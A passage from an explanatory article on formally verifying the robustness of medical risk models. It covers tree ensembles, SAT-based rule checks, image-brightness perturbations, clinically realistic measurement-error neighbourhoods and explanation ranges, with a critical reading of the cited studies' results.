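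The same three researchers describe a more targeted search, called Veritas, in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020). Veritas picks one leaf per tree, in order, and always continues with the partial choice that has the highest upper limit. It calculates this limit by adding the points so far to the highest leaf that is still compatible in each remaining tree. For the woman of 62, the search starts with an upper limit of 8. Once it has chosen a leaf of Tree 1, the limit is 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 if her pressure is 140 or more and 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 if it is lower. Both are below 7, so the proof is finished before the search has chosen a leaf in either of the other two trees. Veritas also finds actual inputs with high totals along the way, and any input whose total reaches the threshold is a counterexample.

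*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports verification times from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending mainly on the data set and growing exponentially with the size of the model. Boosted trees seemed quicker to verify than random forests, but the type of ensemble may not be the reason, because the boosted trees were also less robust and the models differed in depth and number of trees.

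### Trees designed for checking

A hospital that has not yet trained its model can instead train one that is easy to verify. The 2023 study by Calzavara and colleagues starts from how trees interfere with one another. Suppose three trees vote, with thresholds of 10, 12 and 17 for one risk factor. A patient's value is 11 and may change by up to 2. Lowering it to 10 flips the first tree's vote, and raising it above 12 flips the second's. No single value flips both, so the majority is safe even though two of the three trees are unstable.

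Conflicts like this one arise only when thresholds are close together. The researchers therefore require thresholds for the same risk factor in different trees to be more than 2k apart, where k is the largest change allowed. A risk factor can then affect at most one tree in any patient's box. The verifier checks each tree separately and counts those that can flip. If they form a majority, a counterexample exists; otherwise, the patient is locally robust. The check is exact, and its running time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the ensemble.

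This is a severe restriction for a medical model. With a box of ±5 mmHg, thresholds in different trees must be more than 10 mmHg apart, so the 135 and 140 in the invented ensemble would break the rule. If the thresholds lie between 80 and 200 mmHg, at most 12 trees can use systolic pressure. In the researchers' experiments, any two trees from a standard forest broke the rule, because the trees kept splitting on the same important features at the same thresholds. The researchers' training program moves such thresholds apart by random amounts and discards trees that it can't repair.

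On images of handwritten digits, ordinary and restricted forests of 101 trees were both 99% accurate at the widest neighbourhood tested, but the restricted forest was robust on 94% of images, compared with 62% to 72% for the ordinary one. Checking the restricted forest on the whole test set of about 4,200 images took 129 seconds. SILVA, an established verifier, left 166 images unresolved on the ordinary forest even with ten minutes for each. On malware data, however, the restriction reduced accuracy from 98% to 88%. All four data sets had at least 254 features, which gave the thresholds room to spread out. A table with eight risk factors would leave far less room, and the study did not include one.

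### Diabetes and breast-cancer records

In *Beyond Robustness*, an earlier study from the same university, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) did use medical tables. They trained small forests on public diabetes and breast-cancer data, rescaled every risk factor to run from 0 to 1, and allowed changes of 0.03 for diabetes and 0.15 for breast cancer. In the main experiments only one risk factor could change at a time. This neighbourhood is much smaller than a box, so a patient who passes could still have a counterexample in which two factors change together.

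In this study, a prediction counts as "robust" only if it is also correct. The published shares fit a diabetes test set of 154 people. An ordinary forest of nine trees, each three levels deep, classified 115 of them correctly, but 14 of these could lose their correct category. A forest of the same size, trained with a method designed for robustness, classified 116 correctly, of whom only 2 could lose their correct category. For breast cancer, the shares fit a test set of 135 people. The ordinary forest was correct for 130 and robust for 127, and the specially trained one was correct for 131 and robust for 129.

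These counts come from an exact verifier. The researchers also built their own analysis, which maps the unstable parts of the whole risk-factor space once for each model. The map is conservative, so it can miss some robust patients. For diabetes, it confirmed 97 of the 101 robust patients in the ordinary forest and 112 of the 114 in the other. On 20 processor threads, the analysis took seconds for nine trees and about 16 minutes for 17, so it would be impractical for the hundreds of trees that boosted models often contain.

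### Rules for a critical-care forest

In *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence*, Gisolfi (2022) took a different approach to deciding whether a nurse can deal with a bedside alarm or should call a doctor. Gisolfi turned voting forests into Boolean formulas whose variables record whether a measurement is below a given threshold. A SAT solver then either finds true-or-false values that satisfy the formula or proves that none exist.

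Gisolfi trained two forests of ten trees on the same cases, one with a nurse's severity labels and the other with a doctor's. Gisolfi also wrote six example rules, one of which requires that a heart rate above 130 always count as high severity. Because a rule fixes the right answer in advance, it can expose a predicted category that is stable but wrong.

The solver looked for rule violations within 0.08 standard deviations of the 837 training cases on every measurement. Each leaf votes "high severity" if the share of severe training cases in it reaches a cut-off. With a cut-off of one half, the forest based on the nurse's labels satisfied three of the six rules, and the forest based on the doctor's labels satisfied one. Lowering the cut-off makes the forests satisfy more rules but also causes more false alarms. The doctor's forest could guarantee an alert at an oxygen saturation of 75% or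 less only by treating every case as severe, and neither forest could guarantee an alert for blood pressure above 150/100 without doing the same.

When the solver searched the whole space instead of staying near the training cases, both forests broke all six rules. Some of those violations involve patients who could not exist, but the result also means that a proof near past patients does not cover patients unlike them. Gisolfi suggests either flagging such a patient as uncovered or rerunning the check around that patient's own values.

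In *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks*, Stepka, Gisolfi and Dubrawski (2024) extend the method to Bayesian networks, which link risk factors and outcomes through conditional probabilities. One test network was ALARM, a 37-variable model of patient monitoring. Translating it took about 220 seconds, and each query then took 6.6 seconds on average. The paper's motivation is healthcare, but its worked example is about bank loans.

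### The next patient

A hospital tests its model on past patients and then uses it on new ones. Calzavara and colleagues object that proving the model robust for one patient guarantees nothing about a slightly different patient who might have been in the test set instead.

As stated, the objection goes a little too far. The certificate for the woman of 62 covers everyone in her box, so a man of 66 with a pressure of 138 is certain to be low-risk as well. But it doesn't cover all of his own neighbourhood, which runs up to the age of 70. For a patient of 70 with a pressure of 140, the three trees give 5 + 3 + 0 = 8 points, which is high-risk. This is a counterexample for his neighbourhood, even though he is inside her box.

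Resilience is the stronger property that the researchers propose. Let M(x) be the set of patients similar to x. A model is resilient at x if it is right and locally robust there and, in addition,

for every z in M(x) and every z' in N(z), f(z') = f(z).

In words, every similar patient must have a stable category too.

Ordinary verifiers can prove this for boxes, although the 2021 paper says they can't readily do so because M(x) contains infinitely many patients. If M(x) allows 1 year and 2 mmHg, and each patient's own neighbourhood allows 4 years and 5 mmHg, those neighbourhoods together fill a box of 5 years and 7 mmHg around x. Resilience holds exactly when the category is constant throughout that box. If no step within a neighbourhood changes the category, a chain of such steps from x to a similar patient can't change it either. For the woman of 62, the wider box crosses no new threshold,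 so the same six totals apply and everyone within 1 year and 2 mmHg of her has a certificate as well. When only one risk factor may change at a time, as in the diabetes experiments, the same reasoning leads to one ordinary check per risk factor. The advantage of the researchers' map is that they compute it once and can then look up any number of patients.

The table gives their results. Patients counted as similar if they differed by at most 0.01 on every rescaled risk factor for diabetes, or 0.05 for breast cancer. The lower figure for resilience was proved using the map. The upper figure excludes patients for whom a random search found a similar patient without a robust, correct result.

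| Data and model | Correct | Robust | Resilient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, nine ordinary trees | 74.7% | 65.6% | 61.7% to 62.3% |
| Diabetes, nine trees trained for robustness | 75.3% | 74.0% | 68.8% to 69.5% |
| Breast cancer, nine ordinary trees | 96.3% | 94.1% | 88.9% to 93.3% |
| Breast cancer, nine trees trained for robustness | 97.0% | 95.6% | 86.7% to 88.9% |
| Breast cancer, one ordinary tree, depth 5 | 95.6% | 91.1% | 87.4% |
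| Breast cancer, one tree trained for robustness, depth 5 | 95.6% | 94.1% | 79.3% |

The last two rows are the best argument for the new measure. Special training raised the share of robust patients by three percentage points but lowered the share of resilient ones by eight. The training likely moved the decision boundary just beyond the distance it was set to protect, leaving many patients only slightly farther from the boundary than that. Anyone who compared the two trees on robustness alone would have picked the one that does worse for the next patient. But on the diabetes data, the special training improved both measures.

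Another of their experiments is less persuasive. The researchers made 100 artificial test sets by replacing each patient with a random similar one. At the largest difference they allowed, the robust share for an ordinary forest of seven trees on the diabetes data ranged from 63.0% to 70.1%. They conclude that a lucky test set can give a false sense of security. But with 154 people, a share of about 65% already has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points, so drawing a different 154 people would move it by as much even if resilience were not measured.

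Resilience does not fully resolve the question either, because the similar patients have similar patients of their own. Each time the requirement is extended to include them, the box widens again, and near the decision boundary the requirement must eventually fail.

### Requiring robustness only where the model is confident

A global check needs an exemption near the decision boundary, and for trees the map of unstable regions can define it directly. The model returns its category in stable regions and "no reliable prediction" elsewhere, so two neighbours can never receive different categories. On the diabetes data, the ordinary nine-tree forest would withhold 18 of its 115 correct answers, and the specially trained one would withhold only 4 of 116.

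Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, use the model's own confidence for the exemption. Their requirement is that

for every x and every x' in N(x), if conf(x) > κ, then f(x') = f(x),

where conf(x) is the network's highest class probability and κ is a chosen cut-off. Only one of the two neighbours has to be confident. The group's 2026 work, which needs both to be, is more lenient.

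The check joins two copies of the network, gives each its own input, and uses the verifier Marabou to look for two close inputs that the network puts in different categories, at least one of them with high confidence. Marabou can't handle the formula that turns raw outputs into probabilities, so the check approximates it with 35 straight segments. This adds practically no error with two categories, but with three the confidence can be off by about 0.17.

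None of the four test networks was medical or had more than 50 neurons. The most detailed result is for credit applications, where Marabou found counterexamples below a confidence of 0.7 and proved the requirement above 0.75. A search for the lowest workable cut-off took 45 seconds.

If such a proof existed for a risk model, it would answer the objection about the next patient whenever the model's confidence was above the cut-off. The doctor could check the confidence and know, without running the verifier again, that no small change could alter the patient's risk category.

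The credit result shows how little the proof can mean, though. Athavale and colleagues state that above 0.75 the network is robust for all input distances. Taken literally, this means that if the network were more than 75% confident about one applicant, it would have to put every other possible applicant in the same category. But the counterexamples at lower confidence prove that the network uses both categories. So the network is never more than 75% confident about anybody, and the requirement holds because it applies to no one. Athavale and colleagues warn that a network with low confidence can be "vacuously safe". But if a network is confident without good reason, the proof would certify its mistakes along with its correct answers.

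Confidence also needs a new definition to suit a medical threshold. The patient with a ten-year risk of 7.3% has a 92.7% chance of staying free of cardiovascular disease. A network that reported those two probabilities would appear very confident, even though her risk is only 0.2 percentage points below the treatment threshold of 7.5%. Measuring confidence as distance from the threshold would solve that problem, but her score would then fall below any sensible cut-off for confidence, so the global proof would not apply to her and her doctor would still need a local check.

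## Choosing the neighbourhood: medical images and measurement error

A certificate is more useful to a doctor if its neighbourhood contains the changes that really happen. In *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam (2026) argue that the usual box does not contain these changes for medical images. Two X-rays of the same chest rarely differ only by independent specks of noise. A longer exposure, for example, also changes the brightness of the whole image at once.

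They therefore compared two kinds of neighbourhood. In the box, each pixel can change independently by up to a set amount. In the brightness shift, every pixel changes by the same amount β, from −b to b (pixel values that would leave the valid range stop at its edge).

The images came from two public collections, one of chest X-rays with or without pneumonia and one of close-up photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion, all shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels. For each collection, the researchers trained a plain network with two hidden layers and a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over the image. The networks correctly classified about 83% of X-rays and 69% to 71% of skin images. Two verifiers, Marabou and α,β-CROWN, then checked each of the four networks on 20 correctly classified images, using both kinds of neighbourhood at two sizes. Of the 640 runs, 416 ended in a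 proof, 145 in a counterexample and 79 in "unknown".

Each cell below gives the numbers of proofs, counterexamples and unknowns out of 40 runs. Sizes are in steps on a 0–255 brightness scale.

| Network | Smaller box | Larger box | Brightness ±5 | Brightness ±10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, plain | ±1: 40 / 0 / 0 | ±3: 34 / 6 / 0 | 34 / 6 / 0 | 30 / 10 / 0 |
| X-rays, convolutional | ±1: 40 / 0 / 0 | ±3: 38 / 1 / 1 | 31 / 4 / 5 | 6 / 19 / 15 |
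| Skin, plain | ±3: 38 / 2 / 0 | ±5: 34 / 6 / 0 | 33 / 7 / 0 | 26 / 13 / 1 |
| Skin, convolutional | ±3: 20 / 10 / 10 | ±5: 4 / 14 / 22 | 8 / 21 / 11 | 0 / 26 / 14 |

Brightness shifts produced 106 counterexamples, while boxes produced 39. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam conclude that brightness shifts expose more severe failures than pixel noise and are harder to verify.

### Is a brightness shift really worse than noise?

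A box contains every image that a brightness shift of the same size can produce. A box of ±5, for example, lets each pixel change by up to 5 in either direction, which includes changing all of them by the same amount. If a verifier proves a property for every image in the box, the property also holds under the brightness shift, and any counterexample found under the brightness shift also lies in the box.

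The comparison gives the opposite result because the brightness shifts were, on average, two and a half times as large as the boxes. The shifts were 5 and 10, while the boxes were 1 and 3 for X-rays and 3 and 5 for skin images. The paper's most striking contrast is for the convolutional X-ray network, which had 23 counterexamples under the brightness shifts and 1 under the boxes. The shift of 10 produced 19 of the 23.

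Only the skin images allow brightness and the box to be compared at the same size, ±5. For the plain network, the verifiers found 7 counterexamples with brightness and 6 with the box. Both counts can't be right if the runs used the same images, because the verifiers settled every run and the 34 box proofs allow at most 6 brightness counterexamples. An odd count such as 7 is also impossible if two verifiers settled the same 20 images and always agreed, as the paper reports. Either an answer is wrong or the runs did not match.

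For the convolutional network, verifiers found 21 counterexamples with brightness shifts and 14 in the box, but they also left 22 of the box runs unresolved. The 21 counterexamples involve at least 11 images, all of which also have counterexamples in the box, whether or not a verifier found them. The most likely reason for the gap is that finding a bad brightness shift means searching over one number instead of hundreds. The results also count against the claim that brightness is harder to verify, since at ±5 the shift left half as many runs unresolved as the box did.

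The comparison of the verifiers is on firmer ground. Marabou reached no result on 71 problems within its limit of 120 seconds, and α,β-CROWN settled 68 of them, with 62 counterexamples and 6 proofs. The two agreed on all 249 problems that both settled. (The outcomes in this comparison add up to 406, 160 and 74, not the 416, 145 and 79 reported for the whole study, so the paper may combine two versions of its results.)

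### Equal sizes, on a runway

We have to look outside medicine for a comparison of brightness shifts and noise at equal sizes. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) used Marabou to check an Airbus prototype that sorts small grey images into aircraft, vehicles, people and empty runway. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. Of the 1,097 images for which the analysis finished in time, a brightness shift of up to 0.1 could change the category of 24. Noise of the same size, varying independently from pixel to pixel, could change it for 829, and Marabou proved only 14 images safe. Even noise of up to 0.05 could change the category of more images (325) than a brightness shift of up to 0.5 (139).

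Containment guarantees that noise does at least as much damage, so the direction of this result is no discovery about the classifier. The size of the gap is. A simple case shows where it comes from. Suppose the margin between the top two categories is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights wᵢ. Then the largest possible fall in the margin is

ε × Σ|wᵢ| for a box of ±ε, and b × |Σwᵢ| for a brightness shift of ±b.

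If two pixels have weights 1 and −1, the box can lower the margin by 2ε because it lets each pixel change independently by up to ε. A brightness shift changes both pixels equally, so it can't lower the margin. Networks that recognise edges similarly compare neighbouring pixels, so a uniform change in brightness mostly cancels out.

Verifiers take an independent interval for each input, so they cannot directly represent a brightness shift shared by every pixel. Elboher and colleagues put one extra neuron in front of the network, which holds the shift and adds it to every pixel. The verifier can then treat the shift as a single free input. If the pixels also keep small intervals of their own, the check covers a shared shift and independent noise together. With noise of 0.05 and a shift of 0.1, the network failed this check on 371 images.

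A shift of the whole image combined with separate noise in each pixel is probably the best description of a real X-ray, and it keeps the sound part of DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam's argument. If exposure can move a whole image by 10 steps while noise moves single pixels by 3, a certificate for a box of ±3 does not cover that change in exposure. Whether exposure does vary by 10 steps would have to be measured. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam cite studies of exposure and lighting but do not derive the sizes of their shifts from them. Other changes need their own models. For example, VeriVITAL's *Medical Imaging*, a tutorial on verifying medical image classifiers, includes the bias field of an MRI scanner, which is an uneven brightness across the picture.

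### How much do blood pressure and creatinine vary?

The same question applies to a box around a patient's risk factors. The GRACE tool allowed systolic pressure to vary by ±3 mmHg and creatinine by ±0.1 mg/dL. These ranges can be judged against published measurements.

The blood pressure range of ±3 mmHg is too narrow for almost any purpose. In Mamun and colleagues' survey, 95% of pairs of readings from the same person in the same visit should lie within 9.6 mmHg of each other. If the differences follow a bell curve, about half of all second readings would be more than 3 mmHg from the first. *Reliability and device objectivity*, a study of 65 young, healthy adults, found that readings taken without a proper rest were 5 to 8 mmHg higher, and that two validated monitors differed by 11 to 13 mmHg on average. Home readings over a week vary more than readings within one visit. *The importance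 of experience*, an analysis of the TASMINH4 trial, puts their standard deviation for a single patient at 11.8 mmHg.

For creatinine, the answer depends on the patient. Ridzuan, Zamre and colleagues (2026), in *Analytical Imprecision and Reference Change Values for Longitudinal Monitoring*, collected 22 months of quality-control data from 29 Malaysian clinic laboratories. They combined the laboratories' own error, CVₐ, with the natural variation within a stable person, CVᵢ, to get the smallest difference between two results that probably reflects a real change:

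reference change value = 1.96 × √2 × √(CVₐ² + CVᵢ²).

With laboratory variation of 2.7% to 3.5% and variation within a person of 4.4%, this comes to 14% to 16%. For a creatinine of 0.7 mg/dL, that is about 0.1 mg/dL, the same as the range in the GRACE tool. For a patient with failing kidneys and a creatinine of 3.0 mg/dL, it is about 0.45 mg/dL. A percentage range fits better here than a fixed amount, and it is safe because creatinine is never zero.

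These figures describe people in a stable condition, which emergency patients often aren't. Niemantsverdriet, Pieters and colleagues (2021) studied 17,928 emergency visits in Utrecht that led to admission and a second creatinine test 6 to 24 hours later (*GFR estimation is complicated by a high incidence of non-steady-state serum creatinine*). Between the two tests, creatinine rose by more than normal variation in 7.3% of visits and fell by more than that in 21.4%.

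Whether the box should include changes like these depends on what the doctor wants to know. GRACE uses the values on admission, so a creatinine that falls overnight doesn't make the first result wrong. To check whether the admission score is right, the doctor needs a box that covers measurement error. Checking whether tomorrow's score would be the same requires a much wider box, and the two certificates should have different names.

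### The same patients in a different box

A hospital that built its box from measurement error would fix the age, which it knows, and allow for errors of 10 mmHg in systolic pressure, 15% in creatinine and 10 beats per minute in heart rate. Consecutive resting heart rates in the monitor study differed by about 3 to 4.5 beats per minute on average, which implies 95% limits of roughly 7 to 11. The table applies both boxes to the two men from the GRACE example and to a third man, who is 54 and differs from them only in his systolic pressure of 112 mmHg. It assumes that the points keep changing at the same rate beyond the original ranges. The high-risk category begins at 145 points.

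| Patient | Score | Lowest score, GRACE tool's box | Lowest score, measurement box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 52 | 156 | 138.5 | about 147 |
| Man of 54 | 156 | 152.5 | about 147 |
| Man of 54, pressure 112 | 150 | 146.5 | about 141 |

The new ranges change who gets a certificate, even though the patients and the score are the same. The tool had flagged the man of 52 only because he was close to an age that isn't his, so he now gains a certificate. The third man loses his because ordinary measurement errors in his blood pressure and heart rate could change his result to low-risk, and the original ranges were too narrow to show this.

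### Errors that move together, and patients who can't exist

A check over a box treats unlikely combinations of errors the same as likely ones. The lowest score in the measurement box is at a corner, where three errors reach their limits at once, all in the direction that lowers the score. If the errors are independent and each has a 2.5% chance of going that far, this happens in about one in 64,000 patients. Independent errors partly cancel, so the score would change by less than 6 points about 95% of the time, compared with nearly 9 points in the worst case.

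Independence is a fair assumption for heart rate and blood pressure, at least within one visit. Mamun and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.046 between changes in heart rate and changes in systolic pressure. Independence is a poor assumption for systolic and diastolic pressure, which come from the same cuff. The monitor that gave the higher systolic readings also gave diastolic readings about 7 mmHg higher, so changing the monitor shifts both readings together, much as changing the exposure shifts the pixels of an X-ray together.

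A score might add 0.4 points per mmHg of systolic pressure and subtract 0.3 per mmHg of diastolic. In a box of ±12 mmHg systolic and ±7 mmHg diastolic, the score can move by up to 4.8 + 2.1 = 6.9 points. If the two errors always have the same sign and stay in that proportion, it can move by only 4.8 − 2.1 = 2.7 points. The extra neuron from the runway study would work here too, with one input for the monitor's error feeding into both pressures.

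Some points in a box describe impossible patients, such as one whose body mass index doesn't match the recorded height and weight. These points can produce a false counterexample, but they can't invalidate a proof, because a proof for the whole box covers every real patient inside it. So it makes sense to check the plain box first and stop if the verifier finds a proof. If it finds a counterexample, somebody has to ask whether such a patient could exist. If not, the hospital adds a rule that excludes such patients and runs the check again.

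### Categories that somebody recorded wrongly

Martins and colleagues based their decision to keep the four category factors fixed on how similar two patients are. A recording error is different because the patient stays the same and only the entry is wrong, and the error may be large.

The case of the 54-year-old man shows how much can depend on the choice of neighbourhood. He scores 156 points, and the model rates him as high-risk throughout both boxes, but 67 of those points are for ST deviation on his electrocardiogram. If a doctor misread the trace and there was no ST deviation, the correct score is 89, far below the high-risk threshold.

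Letting all the categories vary freely would be useless, because a single change can move the score by more than 50 points and hardly any patient would keep a certificate. A more practical neighbourhood allows one wrong entry at a time. GRACE has three yes-or-no factors and four Killip classes, which gives six possible single errors for each patient. With the original record, that makes seven boxes, which would take about a fifth of a second to search at the speed reported for Spin. The result would be most helpful if the tool listed the errors separately, so that a doctor would see "high-risk unless the ST reading is wrong" instead of just "not confident" and know which entry to check again.

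### Counterexamples that an expert would accept

Even in a well-chosen neighbourhood, a change of category is not always a mistake. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) give the example of a handwritten 0 that a verifier alters until the network reads it as a 6. This is a counterexample by the usual definition, but the altered image does look like a 6, so a person who saw it would find no fault with the network.

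They formalise this with an oracle, an ideal expert who assigns each image the set of all reasonable labels. If O(x') is that set, a counterexample x' is a false positive when f(x') is in O(x') and a true positive when it isn't. Since no human could judge thousands of images, they replace the expert with a vote among other networks. For digits, a label counts as reasonable if at least three of nine networks choose it.

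α,β-CROWN found 695 counterexamples on one digit network, and the vote classed 48 of them (6.9%) as false positives. It classed 12 of 615 (2.0%) as false positives on a network for photographs of everyday objects. The researchers then checked the same counterexamples by eye. Among the digits, they overturned 13 of the 48 and found another 44 that the vote had missed, for a total of 79 false positives, or 11.4%. (The paper gives 12.86%, which doesn't match its own counts.) The same procedure gives 35 for the photographs, or 5.7%. The vote therefore identified fewer than half of the false positives in either collection.

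Afzal and colleagues also changed the property itself, allowing the network to give any label that is reasonable for the original image according to the vote. Among the new counterexamples for the digit network, only 3.2% were false positives. Afzal and colleagues argue that the usual definition can stop verifiers from certifying a trustworthy network. Their results support this only slightly, because the number of images with a proof rose from 294 to 307 out of 993. Most of the images that failed the ordinary check also failed the lenient one.

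No doctor can look at a blood pressure of 138 and a creatinine of 1.2 and see whether the patient will have a heart attack, in the way that anyone can recognise a 6. But a doctor can say that either category would be defensible near the threshold. For the patient with a ten-year risk of 7.3%, a counterexample at 7.6% changes her category but hardly changes her estimated risk. One could define a band, say half a percentage point either side of 7.5%, and count a counterexample only if it takes her beyond the far edge. The verifier would then have to prove that her risk stays below 8%. Most verifiers can do this as easily as the original check, and the result is more useful to the doctor. The width of the band is a medical judgement, though, and a wide band would hide real instability.

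### How much of the neighbourhood is bad?

A formal check fails whether the category changes in one corner of the box or in half of it. In the invented blood pressure and creatinine score from the beginning, which has a threshold of 80, the patient who scores 77 is low-risk, and only about 3% of her box is high-risk. Another patient, with 140 mmHg and 1.20 mg/dL, scores exactly 80. He is high-risk, but half of his box is low-risk. The verifier returns a counterexample for both patients, even though her category is fairly secure and his is little better than chance.

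Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, use a measure that separates these cases. Probabilistic local robustness is the share of the neighbourhood that keeps the category:

share(x) = the probability that f(x') = f(x), when x' is drawn evenly at random from N(x).

The category stays the same in 97% of the box for the woman and 50% for the man. A certificate requires 100%, so even a very high share isn't enough. For example, if the category changes only when each of eight risk factors is in the worst tenth of its range, it changes in one hundred-millionth of the box, and the formal check still fails.

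RoMA needs no access to the inside of the model. It draws thousands of points from the neighbourhood, records the confidence of the runner-up category at each, and tests whether those confidences follow a bell curve, transforming them if they don't. It then uses the fitted curve to estimate how often the runner-up would win. On networks small enough for an exact count, RoMA was off by at most 1%. On aircraft networks for which the exact method hadn't finished after 24 hours, RoMA took less than 16 minutes. An error of 1% is small enough to tell 97% from 50%, but far too large to confirm that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 cases. For such rare events, the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve in a region where there may be no samples.

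For GRACE, a program can try every combination in the box and count those that change the category, so there's no need to estimate.

Drawing points evenly from the box is also a choice of neighbourhood, and it doesn't match real errors, which are mostly small but occasionally larger than the box allows. Suppose the first patient's true values are the ones on her record, and new measurements scatter around them as much as the blood pressure and creatinine studies suggest. Then the chance that a new pair of measurements would classify her as high-risk is about 6%, twice the share of her box that is bad. For the patient at exactly 80 points, the chance is still about 50%.

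The case of the 52-year-old man shows most clearly why the share should not be read as the probability that a patient's rating is wrong. About 22% of the combinations in his box in the GRACE tool are low-risk, but in all of them he is 48 or 49. With his age fixed at 52 and the other ranges unchanged, no low-risk combinations remain.

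## Finding how far each risk factor can move

A check covers only the region chosen for it. If the verifier finds a counterexample within ±10 mmHg, the doctor doesn't learn whether the patient's category would hold at ±9 or fail even at ±1. *LEVIS* (2024) presents a method that searches for the largest region in which every output meets the requirement, rather than checking a given region.

### Bisection on a single radius

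The simplest search changes the size of the box but keeps its shape. It starts with a box that covers realistic measurement error and multiplies all its half-widths by the same number r, so r = 1 gives the whole box and r = 0.5 gives a box half as wide in every direction. Each box contains all the smaller ones, so a proof at one value of r also holds at every smaller value, and a counterexample at one value is also a counterexample at every larger value.

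Bisection narrows down the limit by repeatedly testing the value halfway between the largest r with a proof and the smallest r with a counterexample. Each conclusive result halves the gap, so ten shrink it about a thousandfold. FANNet found its noise tolerances by reducing the range in steps, which takes more checks than bisection when the starting range is far too wide.

The 54-year-old man with a systolic pressure of 112 mmHg has a GRACE score of 150, and the high-risk category begins at 145. The measurement box allowed errors of 10 mmHg in systolic pressure, 10 beats per minute in heart rate and 15% in creatinine, which together can lower his score by about 8.75 points.

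| r tested | Lowest score in the box | Answer | Limit lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141.3 | counterexample | 0 and 1 |
| 0.5 | 145.6 | proof | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.75 | 143.4 | counterexample | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 0.625 | 144.5 | counterexample | 0.5 and 0.625 |
| 0.5625 | 145.1 | proof | 0.5625 and 0.625 |

After five checks, the doctor knows that the man stays high-risk if his blood pressure is off by up to 5.6 mmHg, his heart rate by 5.6 beats per minute and his creatinine by 8%, all at once. For GRACE, a single division gives the exact limit (5/8.75 = 0.57), but there is no such shortcut for a neural network.

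An "unknown" result changes neither limit. If the verifier had run out of time at r = 0.625, the program could have tried values on either side, but some gap between the limits might have remained however long it continued. The doctor should get the largest proven radius and a note that the true limit may be higher.

### Why there is usually no single largest box

Bisection gives one answer because the shape of the box is fixed, but there are usually many once each risk factor can have its own range.

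Let u and v be the amounts by which two risk factors rise, and suppose the patient's risk category stays the same as long as u + v is at most 9. One box allows u up to 9 but keeps v at 0, and another allows u up to 4 and v up to 5. Both are maximal, since raising any limit in either box would let in a counterexample, yet neither box contains the other.

This matters when a program reports ranges to a clinician. In the invented score from the start, a patient with a pressure of 135 mmHg and a creatinine of 1.15 mg/dL has 77 points, and the high-risk category begins at 80. She stays low-risk up to a pressure of 142 if her creatinine is unchanged, and up to a creatinine of 1.29 if her pressure is unchanged. But if both readings are that high, she has 82.6 points and is high-risk.

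A doctor who hears that "her blood pressure is safe up to 142" will probably assume that this holds whatever the next blood test shows. The limit should therefore come with the condition that every other factor stays as recorded, or the program should give the whole box of ranges that hold together, such as a pressure of up to 138 with a creatinine of up to 1.23.

Someone also has to choose which of the maximal boxes to report. *On Certifying Non-uniform Bound against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) searches for the box with the largest volume and finds larger boxes than those that give every input the same range. Volume is convenient for medical data because changing the units of creatinine multiplies every volume by the same number and so doesn't change which box is largest.

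But volume does not reflect which measurements are uncertain. In the example with u and v, the largest box is the square in which each can rise by 4.5. If u can realistically be off by 7 and v by only 2, the square leaves out some realistic errors, while a smaller box of 7 by 2 covers them. For a single patient, it therefore makes more sense to scale a realistic box first and then see how much further a factor of interest can move.

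### Growing a box one factor at a time

*Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to widen each factor's range. The program starts from the patient's values and raises the upper limit of one factor by a small step. If the verifier proves that the risk category stays the same throughout the box, the program takes another step. If not, it undoes the last step and starts reducing the lower limit in the same way. When neither limit can move further, it moves to the next factor. Bisection can replace the small steps when the factor has a finite range.

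The factors that a program handles first get most of the available range. For example, if u + v can be at most 9, a program that starts with u raises u's limit to 9 and leaves v fixed at its recorded value.

In *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026) try to divide the available range more evenly between factors. Their first method, Onestep, uses a solver to find the nearest value at which the category changes and stops just short of it. This removes the need for small steps but still favours whichever factor comes first. Their second method, Twostep, first gives each factor only a share of the range available to it. With a share of one half, u could reach 9 but gets 4.5, and v could then reach 4.5 but gets 2.25. In the second round, u grows to 6.75 and v stays at 2.25. This box is maximal too, but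 it leaves both factors some range. A different order or share would produce a different box.

### Which factors settle the category

Some factors may need no limit at all. A verified explanation is a set of risk factors whose recorded values fix the category however the others vary. In symbols, a set E explains f(x) if

for every x' with x'ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in E, f(x') = f(x).

In the original definition, the remaining factors vary over their full ranges. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) defines a version in which they vary only within a stated distance of the patient's values. According to *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), an overview of the field, a result under this version may not hold beyond that distance, but ordinary robustness verifiers can compute it. Local robustness is the special case in which E is empty, because it doesn't require any factor to keep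 its recorded value.

The basic algorithm needs one check per factor:

1. Fix every factor at the patient's value.
2. Release one factor, so that it varies along with any released earlier.
3. Run the verifier. If it finds a proof, leave the factor free. If it finds a counterexample, fix the factor again.
4. Repeat for the next factor until each has had a turn.

The factors still fixed at the end are the explanation, and all of them are necessary. Each stayed fixed because releasing it produced a counterexample. Releasing it at the end would still produce one, because every factor that was free during the earlier check is still free.

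For example, the invented three-tree model gives 4 points to a 66-year-old man with a blood pressure of 138 mmHg, and its high-risk category begins at 7 points. His neighbourhood extends 4 years and 5 mmHg in either direction. If the program lets his blood pressure vary first, the total never exceeds 6, so the pressure stays free. When the program also lets his age vary, the verifier finds a counterexample with 8 points at 70 years and 140 mmHg. His age must therefore stay fixed, and it is the explanation. If the program starts with his age instead, the explanation is his blood pressure.

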